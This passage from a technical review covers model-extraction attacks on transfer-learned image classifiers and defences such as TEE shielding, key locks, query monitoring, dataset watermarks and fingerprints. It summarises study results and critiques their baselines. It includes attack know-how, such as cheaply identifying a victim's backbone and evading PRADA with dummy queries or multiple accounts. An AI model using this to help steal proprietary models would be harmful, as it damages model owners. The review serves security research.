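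Some of that loss probably comes from the other transformer being a weaker starting point. It was pretrained on a smaller dataset, without labels, by filling in hidden parts of pictures. The study didn't test the reverse case, in which the victim uses this transformer and the attacker tries both.

Another experiment in *StolenLoRA* suggests why the backbone matters so much for attackers with unrelated photographs. The researchers trained a clone with the other backbone on the victim's own training images. Its predictions stayed close to the victim's on test images from the task but diverged on random web pictures. Two backbones can evidently support nearly the same bird classifier and still respond differently to unrelated photographs. An attacker who sends such photographs learns how the victim responds to them, which is useful mainly if the clone represents them the same way.

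More suitable queries reduced the gap. A language model wrote image descriptions from the class names, and Stable Diffusion generated pictures from them. The attacker then queried the victim with the pictures for which the clone's prediction was uncertain or differed from the intended class. On birds, this raised the accuracy of the clone with the other backbone from 6.77% to 50.14%.

### Victims trained from scratch

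If shared features help the attacker, a victim trained from scratch should be harder to copy. Atli and colleagues tested this with two pretrained ResNet-34 victims and two small networks trained from random weights. In each case, the attacker sent the victim 100,000 ImageNet photographs, received soft labels, and used them to train clones that started from ImageNet weights.

| Victim | Victim's accuracy | ResNet-34 clone | VGG16 clone |
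|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic signs, pretrained ResNet-34 | 98.1% | 94.8% | 90.1% |
| Traffic signs, 5 layers, from scratch | 91.5% | 54.5% | 56.2% |
| CIFAR-10, pretrained ResNet-34 | 94.6% | 88.2% | 82.9% |
| CIFAR-10, 9 layers, from scratch | 84.5% | 61.4% | 64.7% |

The victims trained from scratch were less accurate, but this is unlikely to be the main reason they were harder to clone. On traffic signs, the victim's accuracy was about seven points lower, while the ResNet-34 clone's was 40 points lower. The VGG16 clones also copied the pretrained victims fairly well, despite having a different architecture and different weights. Pretraining on the same dataset may therefore produce features similar enough to make cloning easier.

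The two kinds of victim also differed in size, architecture and training settings, and the study has no ResNet-34 trained from scratch. Oliynyk and colleagues included a ResNet-34 trained from scratch, and when they used real CIFAR-10 images as queries, their clones were about equally accurate whether or not the victim was pretrained. A possible explanation is that the clone depends on the victim's features mainly when the queries are unfamiliar images. If so, training a model from scratch would give its owner little protection against an attacker who has suitable photographs.

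Another objection to these results, and to those of Raj and Varma, is that the ImageNet queries overlap with the ImageNet pretraining data. The victim and clone may give unusually consistent responses to pictures they were both trained on, so an attack with other pictures might fail.

Two studies suggest that the advantage of a shared backbone doesn't depend on ImageNet queries. The random web pictures in *StolenLoRA* came from CC3M, a collection of three million captioned images. *Teacher Model Fingerprinting Attacks Against Transfer Learning* (Chen, Shen and colleagues, 2021) queried four CIFAR-10 victims with CIFAR-100 pictures and received hard labels. With 10,000 queries or more, the clone that shared the victim's backbone had the highest accuracy and fidelity each time.

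Familiar pictures also aren't enough by themselves. In the experiment by Shafran and colleagues, misleading answers reduced the benefit of ImageNet queries even for clones with ImageNet weights.

Zhang and colleagues point out that an attacker may have no suitable pretrained model for a confidential commercial task. None of these victims performs such a task. Someone building a model for one would also have less reason to start from a public model.

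### Identifying the victim's public model

An attacker who wants to use the same backbone as the victim must first identify it. Owners rarely publish this, but the victim's outputs can reveal it. The attacker can make pairs of images that look completely different but have nearly the same features in one candidate backbone. If the victim uses that backbone, its head receives almost the same input for both images and usually gives them the same label. If the victim uses a different backbone, the features differ and the labels match less often.

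Chen and colleagues tested 126 victims, each built by freezing one of seven public models and adding a new head. They correctly identified the public model behind every victim from hard labels alone. Fifty pairs of queries per candidate model were enough, or 700 queries per victim, which would cost about a dollar at 2018 prices.

The method is less reliable outside those conditions. Its accuracy generally fell as the owner fine-tuned more of the backbone. When the victim left out the last two blocks of the public model, the attack identified the backbone in 83 of the 126 cases. It also falsely matched 5 of 18 victims built on GoogLeNet and 5 of 36 trained from scratch, none of which had a backbone among the candidates. The researchers then added a stricter statistical test, and every match it accepted among the original 126 victims was correct.

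Fu and colleagues identified the backbone in 16 of 18 services, all of them with frozen backbones, and their method gave no answer for the other two. It works even if the attacker can query the candidate models but not download them, at an estimated cost of up to $100 per candidate.

Some of those 16 identifications rest on very little evidence. The method counts how many of 50 synthetic images receive the expected label for each of six candidates, then asks whether one candidate's score stands out from the rest. If five candidates score zero and the sixth scores anything above zero, its standardised score is always

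$$z = \frac{6-1}{\sqrt{6}} \approx 2.04$$

This is above the threshold of 1.7 whether the candidate matched on one image or on all 50. The Food-101 service's CLIP backbone was "identified" from a single match. The CIFAR-10 results are more convincing, since the correct backbone matched on 18 to 27 of the 50 images.

Identification also has legitimate uses. Chen and colleagues suggest that the developer of a public model could use it to check whether someone has built a forbidden application on that model. But a match shows only which public model an application was built on. Thousands of unrelated products may use the same backbone, so finding it in a suspected clone is weak evidence that anyone copied the victim.

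### Weaknesses that come with the public model

A victim can also inherit its public model's weaknesses. If an attacker alters a picture slightly so that the public backbone gives it nearly the same features as a picture from another class, the victim's head will probably give both pictures the same label, however the owner trained it. The attacker can prepare the altered picture using the public model, without a clone and with almost no queries to the victim.

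In a 2018 study of transfer learning, Wang and colleagues tried this on four victims, using image changes too small to notice. The table shows how often each victim gave the label the attacker had chosen, and how often it gave any wrong label.

| Victim | Layers the owner trained | Chosen label | Any wrong label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faces | head only | 92.6% | 100% |
| Irises | head only | 95.9% | 100% |
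| Traffic signs | last 6 of 16 | 43.7% | 95.4% |
| Flowers | all | 1.1% | 37.3% |

The more layers the owner trained, the less often the attack produced the chosen label. The tasks and backbones differ between rows, so training method may not be the only cause. Full fine-tuning protects a victim only if it changes the weights enough. When the researchers followed PyTorch's ants-and-bees tutorial, the attack succeeded on 88.0% of images with a frozen backbone and on 87.4% after full fine-tuning. They attribute this to the tutorial's short training and low learning rate. Light fine-tuning helps accuracy when data is scarce, but it leaves the victim close to the public model.

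A much larger study found the weakness in a wider range of models. For *With Great Backbones Comes Great Adversarial Transferability*, Arakelyan, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2025) trained 352 classifiers from 21 families of public backbones, using four ways of fine-tuning and four datasets. Their attack changes an image to push its features in the public backbone away from where they started, without aiming at any particular class. It fooled the victims more often than a strong attack that relies on many queries, and nearly as often as one with full access to the victim's weights. According to *Reasoning Inconsistencies and How to Mitigate Them in Deep Learning* (2025), a thesis that reports the same experiments, this held regardless of how the victim was fine-tuned.

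The two studies measure different things, which may explain why this result seems to contradict the flower result. Arakelyan and colleagues count any wrong label as a success, including on images the victim would have misclassified anyway. Even the flower victim gave a wrong label 37% of the time by this looser standard. Full fine-tuning may therefore stop an attacker from choosing which label the victim gives, but not from causing errors.

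Training more layers can make the victim much less accurate when its owner has little data. In the face-recognition task, with 50 pictures per person, the victim was 97.69% accurate with a frozen backbone, but 19.1% accurate when the owner also trained the two layers below the head. Wang and colleagues propose starting from the frozen version and retraining all layers with a penalty for staying close to the public model's features. On faces, this cut the attacker's success rate at making the victim output a chosen label from 92.6% to 30.9%, while the victim's accuracy fell from 98.55% to 95.69%. The attacker could still make the victim output a wrong label 91% of the time.

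The same retraining makes the backbone harder to identify. When Chen and colleagues applied a version of it to 21 CIFAR-10 victims, their method identified the backbones of 7 instead of all 21, and the victims' average accuracy rose slightly, from 77.5% to 79.1%. With a simpler defense, which crops and resizes each query before classifying it, the method still identified 13 backbones, and average accuracy fell to 72.3%.

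## Does hiding or locking part of a deployed model stop cloning?

Hiding part of a model stops an attacker from copying that part, but it doesn't stop them from training a replacement. In one study, hiding only the last layer of a CIFAR-10 classifier still let an attacker build a clone with 87.55% accuracy from fewer than 500 queries. Hiding the whole model cut the clone's accuracy to 19.88%. That figure probably greatly overstates the protection, because in another study a pretrained clone fine-tuned on 1,000 labelled images reached about 82%.

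### Why a model on a device is exposed

A model in a phone app or a car runs on hardware that its user controls. *TensorShield* (2025) points out that this user can easily read the weights out of the device's memory. *SEALing Neural Network Models in Secure Deep Learning Accelerators* (Zuo, Hua and colleagues, 2020) considers an attacker who taps the connection between a graphics chip and its memory. Either way, the attacker gets an exact copy and doesn't need to train anything.

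A trusted execution environment, or TEE, is an isolated part of a device's hardware that even the operating system can't read. Intel's SGX and ARM's TrustZone are common examples. If the owner runs the model inside a TEE, the user sees only the predicted label. Most of this research assumes the TEE is secure, although attackers have sometimes extracted secrets from TEEs by observing side effects of their computations.

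The usual estimate is that running a whole model in a TEE makes it up to 50 times slower. Neural networks run fastest on graphics cards, and most of those have no TEE. Nvidia's H100 has one, but it cost about $30,000 in June 2024, compared with less than $2,000 for an ordinary high-end card (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024, *TEESlice*).

Zhang, Gong and colleagues (2023), in *No Privacy Left Outside*, measured how much a TEE slows a model on a desktop computer. ResNet-18 processed 7.67 images per second inside Intel's TEE and 288.56 on a graphics card, which is about 38 times as fast. For AlexNet, the graphics card was 76 times as fast. Real-time use needs about 30 images per second, so many owners would rather shield only a few layers in the TEE and leave the rest on the graphics card.

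### Hiding some of the layers

Zhang and colleagues tested five partial-shielding schemes from earlier research. The victim models started from public pretrained models that the attacker could also download. The attacker could send the victim a number of queries equal to less than 1% of the size of its training set, and received only the predicted label for each. Label-only output matches common practice, since all 24 popular Android apps they checked returned only labels.

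The attacker combined the exposed weights with public weights for the hidden parts, then trained the combined model on the victim model's outputs. The table shows the accuracy of the ResNet-18 clones in percent.

| What the owner hides | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | STL-10 | UTKFace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 95.91 | 81.63 | 87.45 | 90.78 |
| The last layer | 87.55 | 70.11 | 86.03 | 85.65 |
| The first four layers | 93.94 | 78.01 | 85.05 | 84.65 |
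| The largest 1% of the weights | 89.92 | 74.84 | 77.08 | 64.99 |
| A random 20% of the layers | 92.61 | 79.28 | 80.83 | 76.43 |
| The non-linear steps, with the other weights scrambled | 91.58 | 78.51 | 84.38 | 89.42 |
| Everything | 19.88 | 15.41 | 21.66 | 45.41 |

Hiding the last layer of a ten-class ResNet-18 protects 5,130 of its 11.2 million weights. The exposed backbone was trained on the victim's 50,000 images, so it probably separates the ten classes well. The attacker needs only enough labels to rebuild the last layer. This is like linear probing, except that the frozen backbone was already trained on the target task.

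Hiding other parts of the network didn't solve the problem. The owner's fine-tuning changes weights throughout the model, so every exposed layer may carry something learned from the private data. Scrambling the weights didn't help much either, because Zhang and colleagues could recover about 95% of them by comparing them with the public model.

They also measured how much of the model an owner would have to hide for clones to do no better than if the whole model were hidden. Depending on the scheme, the TEE had to do 82 to 95% of the computation on average, which removes most of the speed advantage. The amount was also hard to predict. When the owner hid ResNet-18 layers starting from the output, 37% of the computation was enough on UTKFace, but the other three datasets required all of it.

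### Training only the part that will be hidden

In Zhang and colleagues' remedy, also called TEESlice, the owner leaves the public backbone unchanged and trains small private modules, or slices, alongside it, instead of fine-tuning a whole model and then choosing what to hide. A slice takes the features from one layer and feeds its output into a nearby later one, much as an adapter does. The owner then removes the least important slices and retrains the rest, repeating this while accuracy stays within 1% of the ordinary model's.

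The TEE runs the slices and the backbone's non-linear steps. The graphics card does the rest of the backbone's work, which consists of linear operations. But someone watching the card could learn about the slices from the features that pass in and out of the TEE. To prevent this, the TEE adds a random mask r to the features h before sending them. For a linear operation g, it can remove the mask's effect afterwards:

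$$g(h) = g(h+r) - g(r)$$

For example, suppose that g multiplies by 3, the feature is 5 and the mask is 40. The card receives 45 and returns 135. The TEE subtracts 3 × 40 = 120 and gets 15, which is the right answer, but the card never sees the 5. (The real system does this with rounded numbers and remainders after division by a large prime.)

Each mask is safe for only one use, and the TEE or the owner has to compute g(r) in advance, which takes as much work as the original operation. Reviewers worried that a busy device might run out of masks. Zhang and colleagues replied that the owner can send new ones periodically, but their speed measurements don't include the time this takes.

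With TEESlice, ResNet-18 processed 63.81 images per second on CIFAR-10, about eight times as many as with full shielding. The hidden slices did only 3.8% of the computation. ResNet-18's accuracy fell from 95.47% to 93.65% on CIFAR-10 and from 79.94% to 76.79% on CIFAR-100. The researchers report no loss of accuracy, based on a statistical test across eight comparisons, but that is too few to rule out a small average loss.

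Clones of TEESlice models did about as badly as clones of fully hidden models. With ResNet-18, the TEESlice clone scored 31.40% on CIFAR-10, compared with 19.88% for the clone of a fully hidden model, and 10.90% on CIFAR-100, compared with 15.41%. When the researchers varied the number of queries from 50 to 30,000 on CIFAR-100, they found no significant difference between the two kinds of protection.

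We would expect this, because attackers can already download everything that TEESlice exposes. They can still learn from the exposed backbone which public model the owner used, and this can help them clone the owner's model, as we saw in the previous section. But Zhang and colleagues assume that attackers know this even when the whole model is hidden, so they don't count it as a leak in their comparison.

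Other designs expose a trained model and try to make it less useful. MirrorNet puts a less accurate model on the graphics card and corrects its output inside the TEE. Li and colleagues object that the exposed model still leaks some private information, and *Amulet* (2025) raises the same concern about schemes that leave the larger part of a model unprotected. According to the review *Protecting On-Device AI Inference* (2026), TBNet transfers knowledge into a secure model and lets only the final result leave the TEE.

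That review credits TEESlice with "Black-Box level protection", meaning that an attacker learns no more than they could from the model's answers alone. The experiments support this description. How strong this protection is depends on how good a clone someone can make without seeing any private weights.

### Is 19.88% a realistic baseline?

The fully hidden CIFAR-10 victim should be much easier to clone than Zhang and colleagues' results suggest. Their attacker had a public ResNet-18 and could get the victim's labels for in-distribution images. Oliynyk and colleagues' attacker had the same advantages plus 5,000 validation images, and reached about 82%.

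Part of the gap must come from the number of queries. Zhang and colleagues give no exact count, but their attacker used less than 1% of CIFAR-10's training set, which is fewer than 500 images, or 50 per class. A smaller query set is unlikely to explain a 62-point difference, though. In the other study, increasing the training set from 1,000 to 5,000 images improved the clone by only about seven points, so going from 1,000 to 500 shouldn't do so much damage.

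Image size may also matter, since pretrained features can be much less useful on small images. The appendix describes CIFAR-10 images as 32 × 32 pixels and doesn't mention enlarging them. The victim still reached 95.47%, but it had at least a hundred times as many training images with which to adapt to the small format.

The training settings are a more likely cause. Another appendix lists the victims' settings as a batch size of 64 and 100 epochs, with a learning rate that starts at 0.1 and drops to 0.01 after 60 epochs. The paper describes these as the settings for its model-stealing experiments, so the clones probably used them too. A learning rate of 0.1 is a hundred times the rate in PyTorch's ants-and-bees tutorial, and it stopped a pretrained network from converging in Neyshabur and colleagues' X-ray experiment.

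Over 100 epochs, a victim trained on 50,000 images gets about 78,000 weight updates, enough to recover from a poor start. A clone trained on 500 images gets about 800, so large early updates could ruin the public model's features without enough data or training time to rebuild them.

This explanation could still be right even though clones that started from the victim's own exposed layers did well, presumably with the same settings. Those layers already suited the task, so their training errors and weight updates would have been smaller. Only a new run with a lower learning rate could show whether the explanation is correct.

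The results for other networks are stronger evidence that something went wrong in training. For fully hidden models, ResNet-34 clones scored 12.07% on CIFAR-10 and 17.22% on CIFAR-100. CIFAR-100 should be harder, because it has ten times as many classes and the attacker had a tenth as many images of each. A clone that classifies 17% of images correctly with 100 classes should score higher than 12% with only ten. VGG-19, a larger relative of VGG16, scored 10.90% on CIFAR-10, barely above the 10% expected from guessing.

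The same thing happened when the attacker had all but the largest 1% of the weights. The ResNet-34 clone reached 74.68% on CIFAR-100 but 14.31% on CIFAR-10. Unstable training is a more plausible explanation for that pattern than a lack of information about the victim.

### What the gap means for the claimed protection

Using a poorly trained clone of the fully hidden model as the baseline makes full shielding look better and partial shielding look worse. Averaged over three architectures and four datasets, an attacker gets 4.28 times as much accuracy from an unprotected model as from a fully hidden one, and 3.76 to 4.28 times as much under the five partial schemes. For ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, the attacker reaches 95.91% with the unprotected model and 19.88% with the fully hidden one, a ratio of 4.8. If a properly trained clone of the hidden model reached 82%, the ratio would be only 1.2.

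The amount of a model that owners need to hide also depends on this baseline. Hiding the last layer left the attacker with 87.55%, far above 19.88% but only about five points above 82%. An attacker with 1,000 images could also make better use of the exposed backbone, so this small gap doesn't show that hiding one layer is nearly enough. To measure what shielding contributes, researchers would have to give both attackers the same images and tune each one's training separately.

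The case for TEESlice over the older schemes still holds despite this criticism, because its exposed weights contain nothing from the owner's data, whatever the baseline. But TEESlice protects the private weights, which a data-only attacker never needed. *TensorShield* argues that shielding a classifier's ability to decide between categories can fully defend it against model stealing. At best, this limits attackers to what they could achieve with queries or their own labels, and they can achieve a lot that way on an easy task.

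Full shielding still helps the owner. A clone that is 82% accurate makes more than four times as many mistakes as one that is 95.91% accurate, and the difference could be larger on tasks where public models do badly. Shielding also protects the training data. When only the last layer of the CIFAR-10 model was hidden, an attacker could correctly tell whether a picture had been in the training set 65.01% of the time. When everything was hidden, this fell to 50%, the same as guessing.

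Zhang and colleagues also used their clones to alter images to fool the victim model. Every attempt worked when only the last layer was hidden, but 9.12% worked when the whole model was hidden. The second figure comes from the same weak clone, so it may also be too low. Arakelyan and colleagues found that images altered using only a public backbone often fool the classifiers built on it.

### Encrypting only the important weights

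Zuo and colleagues tried to protect weights as they travel between a graphics chip and its memory. Encrypting all the traffic is slow because an encryption unit handles about 8 GB per second and the memory connection can carry more than 160. In their simulations, full encryption cut the chip's processing rate by 30 to 38%.

SEAL encrypts only part of each layer. It ranks groups of weights by the sum of their absolute values, on the theory that small weights matter less to the output, and encrypts the highest-ranked groups. It also encrypts the features that those weights multiply, since an attacker who saw both a layer's inputs and its outputs could work out the weights. With half the weights encrypted in most layers, the processing rate fell by only 5 to 7%.

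To test the protection, the researchers gave an attacker 5,000 CIFAR-10 images and generated 40,000 altered versions, labeled with the victim model's answers. The attacker kept the unencrypted weights fixed and trained replacements for the encrypted ones. Clones averaged about 94% accuracy with nothing encrypted, 80% with 20% of the weights encrypted and 75% with everything encrypted. Encrypting 40% worked about as well as encrypting everything, but the researchers chose 50% because it also protected against altered images.

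But this attacker filled the gaps with random numbers instead of public weights, so the 75% comes from a clone trained from scratch. That clone was still almost four times as accurate as Zhang and colleagues' pretrained clone, although it had about 90 times as many images. Starting from public weights would probably raise its accuracy.

Public weights could also help an attacker make better use of the visible part. When Zhang and colleagues tested a related scheme against an attacker with a public model, hiding the largest 1% of the weights left the ResNet-18 clone at 89.92%. They had to hide the entire model to match their own baseline. SEAL's tests don't show that its 50% is enough against an attacker who starts from a public model, though Zhang and colleagues' baseline is too low for their result to prove that it isn't.

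### Locking a model with a key

Owners can also try to make stolen weights useless without a secret key. AprilPyone and Kiya (2020), in *Training DNN Model with Secret Key for Model Protection*, trained ResNet-18 on scrambled CIFAR-10 pictures. They cut each picture into small blocks and rearranged the colour values within every block in the same secret order. The classifier works well only if the user scrambles new pictures in that order. A block of 4 × 4 pixels has 48 colour values, which have about 10⁶¹ possible orders.

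They then considered an attacker who steals the weights and fine-tunes them to work with a different key. The table shows accuracy in percent. The same network without a lock reached 95.45%.

| Block size | Right key | Wrong key | Fine-tuned on 100 images | On 500 images | On 1,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 × 2 | 94.70 | 25.84 | 18.59 | 34.44 | 46.45 |
| 4 × 4 | 92.26 | 20.01 | 13.33 | 30.54 | 45.46 |
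| 8 × 8 | 86.98 | 14.98 | 12.57 | 33.08 | 40.22 |

MaungMaung and Kiya (2021), in *A Protection Method of Trained CNN Model with Secret Key*, added locks that invert or encrypt some of the colour values. Fine-tuning on 1,000 images gave 40.5 to 55.1% accuracy, depending on the lock, and fine-tuning on 10,000 gave 83.3 to 87.1%. They conclude that the locks are robust because the attacker never matched the original model.

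Neither study compares its stolen models with a free public pretrained model, which would be a more useful comparison for a cloner. With 1,000 images, Oliynyk and colleagues' pretrained ResNet-18 did far better than any of these stolen models, and even their small network trained from scratch reached about 50%. The locked weights therefore seem to have helped the attacker little or no more than random starting weights would, and much less than a public model would.

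The tests may understate how useful the stolen weights are, because the attacker scrambled the training pictures with a new key. Someone who only wants a working classifier has no reason to do that. MaungMaung and Kiya came closer to this case when they fine-tuned models trained on CIFAR-100 for CIFAR-10 without a key. The locks made the features less useful for ordinary pictures, but not useless. After full fine-tuning, the locked models reached 71.1 to 86.2% accuracy, compared with 90.6% for an unlocked one. With only a new head, they reached 26.5 to 52.3%, compared with 72.9%.

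A lock can stop a thief from using the stolen model as it is, but the thief can ignore the stolen weights and fine-tune a public model instead. Some locks are also easy to break. MaungMaung and Kiya guessed a key, tried changes to it and kept those that improved accuracy. This reached 81% accuracy on a CIFAR-10 model that relied only on encrypted colour values, but at most 37% on the other locked models.

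If the model runs on a user's device, the key has to be there too, because the app scrambles each photograph before classifying it. The owner would need a trusted execution environment (TEE) to hide the key, although a key takes up far less space there than a model.

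## Can an owner prevent or prove a clone made without access to the victim?

An owner can't stop someone from fine-tuning a public model on images that person collected and labelled. If the attacker used the owner's images, tests can sometimes show it, but some of the same tests also accuse innocent models. To see why, write θ₀ for the public weights, D_a for the attacker's labelled images and D_v for the owner's. Ignoring random choices in training,

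$$\text{clone} = T_a(\theta_0, D_a) \qquad\qquad \text{victim} = T_v(\theta_0', D_v)$$

where T stands for each side's training procedure and θ₀′ for the victim's starting weights. Nothing the owner does to the victim changes the first expression. The owner has a way in only if D_a contains some of D_v, or if the publisher of θ₀ cooperates.

### Watching and altering queries

Most defences against cloning work on the victim's server. *PRADA* (Juuti, Szyller and colleagues, 2018) measures how far each new image from a customer lies from the nearest one that customer sent earlier with the same predicted label. For ordinary images, these distances roughly follow a bell curve. Attacks that generate queries by perturbing a few seed images produce unnaturally regular distances. Once a customer has sent about 100 images, a statistical test checks whether the distances fit the bell curve and raises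 an alarm if the fit is poor.

PRADA detected one such attack on a digit classifier after 120 queries. An attacker can evade it by adding dummy queries, at three to ten times the original number, or by spreading the queries over several accounts. It also does badly against attackers who send natural photographs. *HODA* (Sadeghzadeh, Sobhanian and colleagues, 2022) found that PRADA detected at most 4.4% of *Knockoff Nets* attacks on a CIFAR-10 classifier within 500 queries.

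HODA measures how difficult each customer's images are for the victim. The owner saves several copies of the victim during its training. An image is easy if an early copy already gives it the final label, and hard if its label keeps changing until late in training. Images like the victim's training data include many easy ones, while unrelated photographs are mostly hard. HODA compares each customer's mix of easy and hard images with the normal mix.

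HODA also works on victim models built by transfer learning. Sadeghzadeh and colleagues fine-tuned all layers of two ImageNet models and attacked them with 50,000 ImageNet photographs. The ranges in the table cover versions of HODA with five and eleven saved copies.

| Victim's task | Victim's accuracy | Clone's accuracy | Attacks caught after 50 queries | After 100 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
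| Bird species | 73.7% | 59.3% | 97.5–99.7% | 100% |
| Everyday objects | 77.2% | 72.2% | 97.3–99.98% | 99.87–100% |

At most 0.02% of simulated honest customers set off an alarm, but their images came from the victim's own test set. Real customers with poor cameras or unusual subjects might set off alarms more often. Attackers can hide unrelated photographs among suitable ones. HODA had trouble detecting a CIFAR-10 attack in which nine out of ten queries were suitable images, although this made the attack ten times as expensive.

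Other defences alter the victim's answers, for example by adding noise to the probabilities. Juuti and colleagues suggest returning the second or third most likely class once an attack is suspected. In a 2025 survey, Zhao and colleagues describe the trade-off between protection and usefulness as unresolved, especially where customers need both high accuracy and strict security.

Monitoring queries or altering the model's answers can't stop a data-only attacker, who sends the victim no queries. Even if the attacker tries the product a few times to learn its classes, that is too few queries for PRADA to test. Shielding or locking the victim's weights doesn't help either, because the attacker never uses them.

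### Marking the images before anyone steals them

If the attacker stole the training images, marks in those images may reveal it. The best-known technique is radioactive data, which Sablayrolles and colleagues introduced in 2020. For each class, the owner picks a random direction u in feature space. They then change the marked pictures imperceptibly, so that each picture's features move slightly in the direction for its class. A classifier trained on these pictures learns to treat that direction as a sign of the class, so the head's weights w for the class tilt towards u. The owner measures the tilt as

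$$\cos(w,u)=\frac{w\cdot u}{\lVert w\rVert\,\lVert u\rVert}$$

If a model was not trained on marked images, u is a random direction relative to it. With 512 features, the cosine is close to zero, with a standard deviation of about 1/√512 ≈ 0.044. A cosine of 0.2 would be 4.5 standard deviations away, which happens by chance about three times in a million. The owner can combine evidence from several classes. On ImageNet, the test detected marked data with a p-value below 10⁻⁴ when only 1% of the training images carried marks.

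This test's advantage over most of the others in this section is that its false-alarm rate doesn't depend on guesses about what innocent models look like. The rate follows from geometry because the owner draws the directions at random.

The calculation is simplest if the clone uses the same frozen public backbone that the owner used to make the marks. If the attacker fine-tuned the backbone or chose another one, the owner first has to align its features with those of the backbone used for marking. In both cases, the owner needs the clone's weights. If the owner can only query the clone, they can check whether it does better on marked pictures than on unmarked versions of the same pictures.

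Other dataset watermarks add a small pattern, such as a coloured patch, to some pictures and give them all the same label. A model trained on the dataset tends to give that label to any picture with the pattern, which the owner can check with ordinary queries. If the label is wrong for the marked pictures, a thief who inspects or relabels the dataset may notice and remove them.

The owner has to add these marks before the theft, and they don't help if the owner's pictures came from the web and the attacker downloaded the unmarked originals.

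### Testing for unmarked images

An owner can use dataset inference to check for signs that a model was trained on particular images, without having marked those images first. Classifiers tend to place their training images further from the boundaries between classes than new images. The owner takes some private training images and some public ones, then adds noise to each until the suspect model's label for it changes. The amount of noise needed indicates the image's distance from the boundary. A small regression model, trained on distances measured on the victim model, turns these measurements into scores. If the private images score significantly higher than the public ones, the owner concludes that the suspect model was stolen.

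Szyller, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *On the Robustness of Dataset Inference*, tried this on an independent model. They split CIFAR-10's training images randomly in half, then trained a victim on one half and the independent model on the other. The test used ten private images, with CIFAR-10's test set as the public images. The score gap is the mean score of the private images minus that of the public ones.

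| Model | Trained on | Accuracy | Score gap | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Victim | first half | 87% | 1.62 | about 10⁻¹⁸ |
| Independent model | second half | 87% | 1.14 | about 10⁻⁸ |
| Independent model | the public images | 64% | −0.29 | 0.46 |

The test flagged the model in the second row as stolen with great confidence, although that model was trained on none of the private images. A data-only attacker with images like the victim's is in the same position. The original evaluation of dataset inference had used only independent models like the one in the third row, which was trained on the same public images as the regression model. On CIFAR-100, the false positive was weaker, with a p-value of about 0.01.

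Szyller and colleagues also calculated the risk of a false accusation for a simplified linear classifier. With m training images, D features that contain only noise and k private images in the test, it is

$$P(\text{false accusation}) = 1-\Phi\left(\sqrt{\frac{kD}{8m}}\right)$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For m = 50,000 and D = 10, the risk is 49% with ten private images and still 31% with 10,000.

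This formula can't explain the CIFAR-10 result, though. Under the formula, more private images reduce the risk by averaging out the noise, but in the experiment they made the false accusation stronger, which suggests a systematic difference between the private and public images. The independent model had trained on neither set, so it should have placed both equally far from its boundaries if they were interchangeable. Perhaps the sets differ slightly, or the regression model learned peculiarities of individual images.

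An owner can guard against the first problem by setting aside a random part of the private images for comparison before training. *LLM Dataset Inference* (2024), which adapts the test to language models, requires held-out data from the same distribution. Even then, the results may be unreliable. *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing* (2026) reports inconsistent outcomes for several such tests on language models. One variant, which uses synthetic text when no held-out data exists, mostly detected the difference between real and synthetic text rather than signs of training.

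Dataset inference can miss real theft too. Szyller and colleagues trained a model on the victim's entire CIFAR-10 training set, but replaced each image with an adversarial version. This moved the decision boundaries enough to raise the p-value to 0.15, so the test no longer flagged the model. The model's accuracy fell from 92% to 86%. On CIFAR-100, the same method lowered accuracy by 13 points.

### DeepTaster and the fine-tuned public model

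Park, Abuadbba and colleagues (2022), in *DEEPTASTER*, tested a case close to the one in this reference, in which the attacker fine-tunes a public model on the victim's stolen dataset. Their method examines the small changes that make a model misclassify an image:

1. Alter a set of pictures so that they fool a model known to have trained on the owner's data.
2. Subtract the original pictures, leaving only the alterations, and convert these into frequency patterns with a Fourier transform.
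3. Repeat this for several architectures, and train a detector to recognise the resulting patterns.
4. Make the same patterns from the suspect, and flag it if the detector recognises more than half of them.

To test fine-tuning, the researchers pretrained a network on 10% to 90% of MNIST, then froze the lowest 30% of its layers and fine-tuned the rest on CIFAR-10. They ran each experiment in the table ten times, except the one on new architectures.

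| Suspect's training | Share flagged |
|---|---|
| All of CIFAR-10, in one of three architectures the detector had seen | 100% |
| 10% of MNIST, then CIFAR-10 | 100% |
| 30% of MNIST, then CIFAR-10 | 100% |
| 50% of MNIST, then CIFAR-10 | 90% |
| 70% of MNIST, then CIFAR-10 | 100% |
| 90% of MNIST, then CIFAR-10 | 80% |
| Only 10% of CIFAR-10 | 40% |
| Only 50% of CIFAR-10 | 60% |
| CIFAR-10, with 5% adversarial images | 60% |
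| CIFAR-10, in two architectures the detector had not seen | 0% |

The method therefore caught 47 of the 50 models that started from MNIST weights. But MNIST weights are a poor starting point for recognising animals and vehicles, and these models reached only 68 to 69% accuracy. A real attacker would start from ImageNet weights or a newer backbone, which could leave weaker traces of the stolen data. The last row is also a serious limitation, since an attacker can choose from many architectures. The method as tested also needs the suspect's weights to compute the alterations, so it would not work on a clone that the owner can reach only through a website.

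The risk of false accusations is also untested. All the innocent models in the study had trained on other datasets, such as MNIST or ImageNet. The detector may identify models trained on the victim's particular images, or any classifier for small pictures of animals and vehicles. Park and colleagues could have distinguished these possibilities by splitting CIFAR-10 into halves, as Szyller and colleagues did. Without such a test, their detection rates can't show that a clone contains stolen data.

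### Fingerprints of the victim itself

A fingerprint tests whether a suspect descends from the victim, through copied weights or through training on its answers. Since good classifiers agree on easy pictures anyway, Guan, Liang and He (2022), in *Are You Stealing My Model?*, use difficult ones, such as collages made from parts of different training images. Their method, SAC, records how similar a model's outputs are for each pair of pictures. If o_i is the list of probabilities for picture i, then

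$$C_{ij}=\frac{o_i\cdot o_j}{\lVert o_i\rVert\,\lVert o_j\rVert} \qquad\qquad \text{distance}=\frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{i,j}\left|C_{ij}^{\text{suspect}}-C_{ij}^{\text{victim}}\right|$$

Suppose a victim model with two classes gives two collages the same probabilities, 0.6 and 0.4, so their similarity is 1. If the suspect model gives one collage 0.9 and 0.1 and the other 0.1 and 0.9, their similarity is 0.22. A large average difference between the two models' similarities over many pairs suggests that the models are unrelated.

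The researchers gave the owner and the attacker separate halves of CIFAR-10. They then compared stolen and independent models in four architectures, training five models of each. One group of independent models averaged 87.8% accuracy, slightly above the victim's 87.3%, so accuracy alone could not have separated them from the stolen ones. SAC separated stolen from independent models perfectly in most tests. For clones trained on the victim's hard labels, its AUC was 1.00, meaning every stolen model was closer to the victim than every independent one. With ordinary pictures instead of collages, the AUC fell to 0.88.

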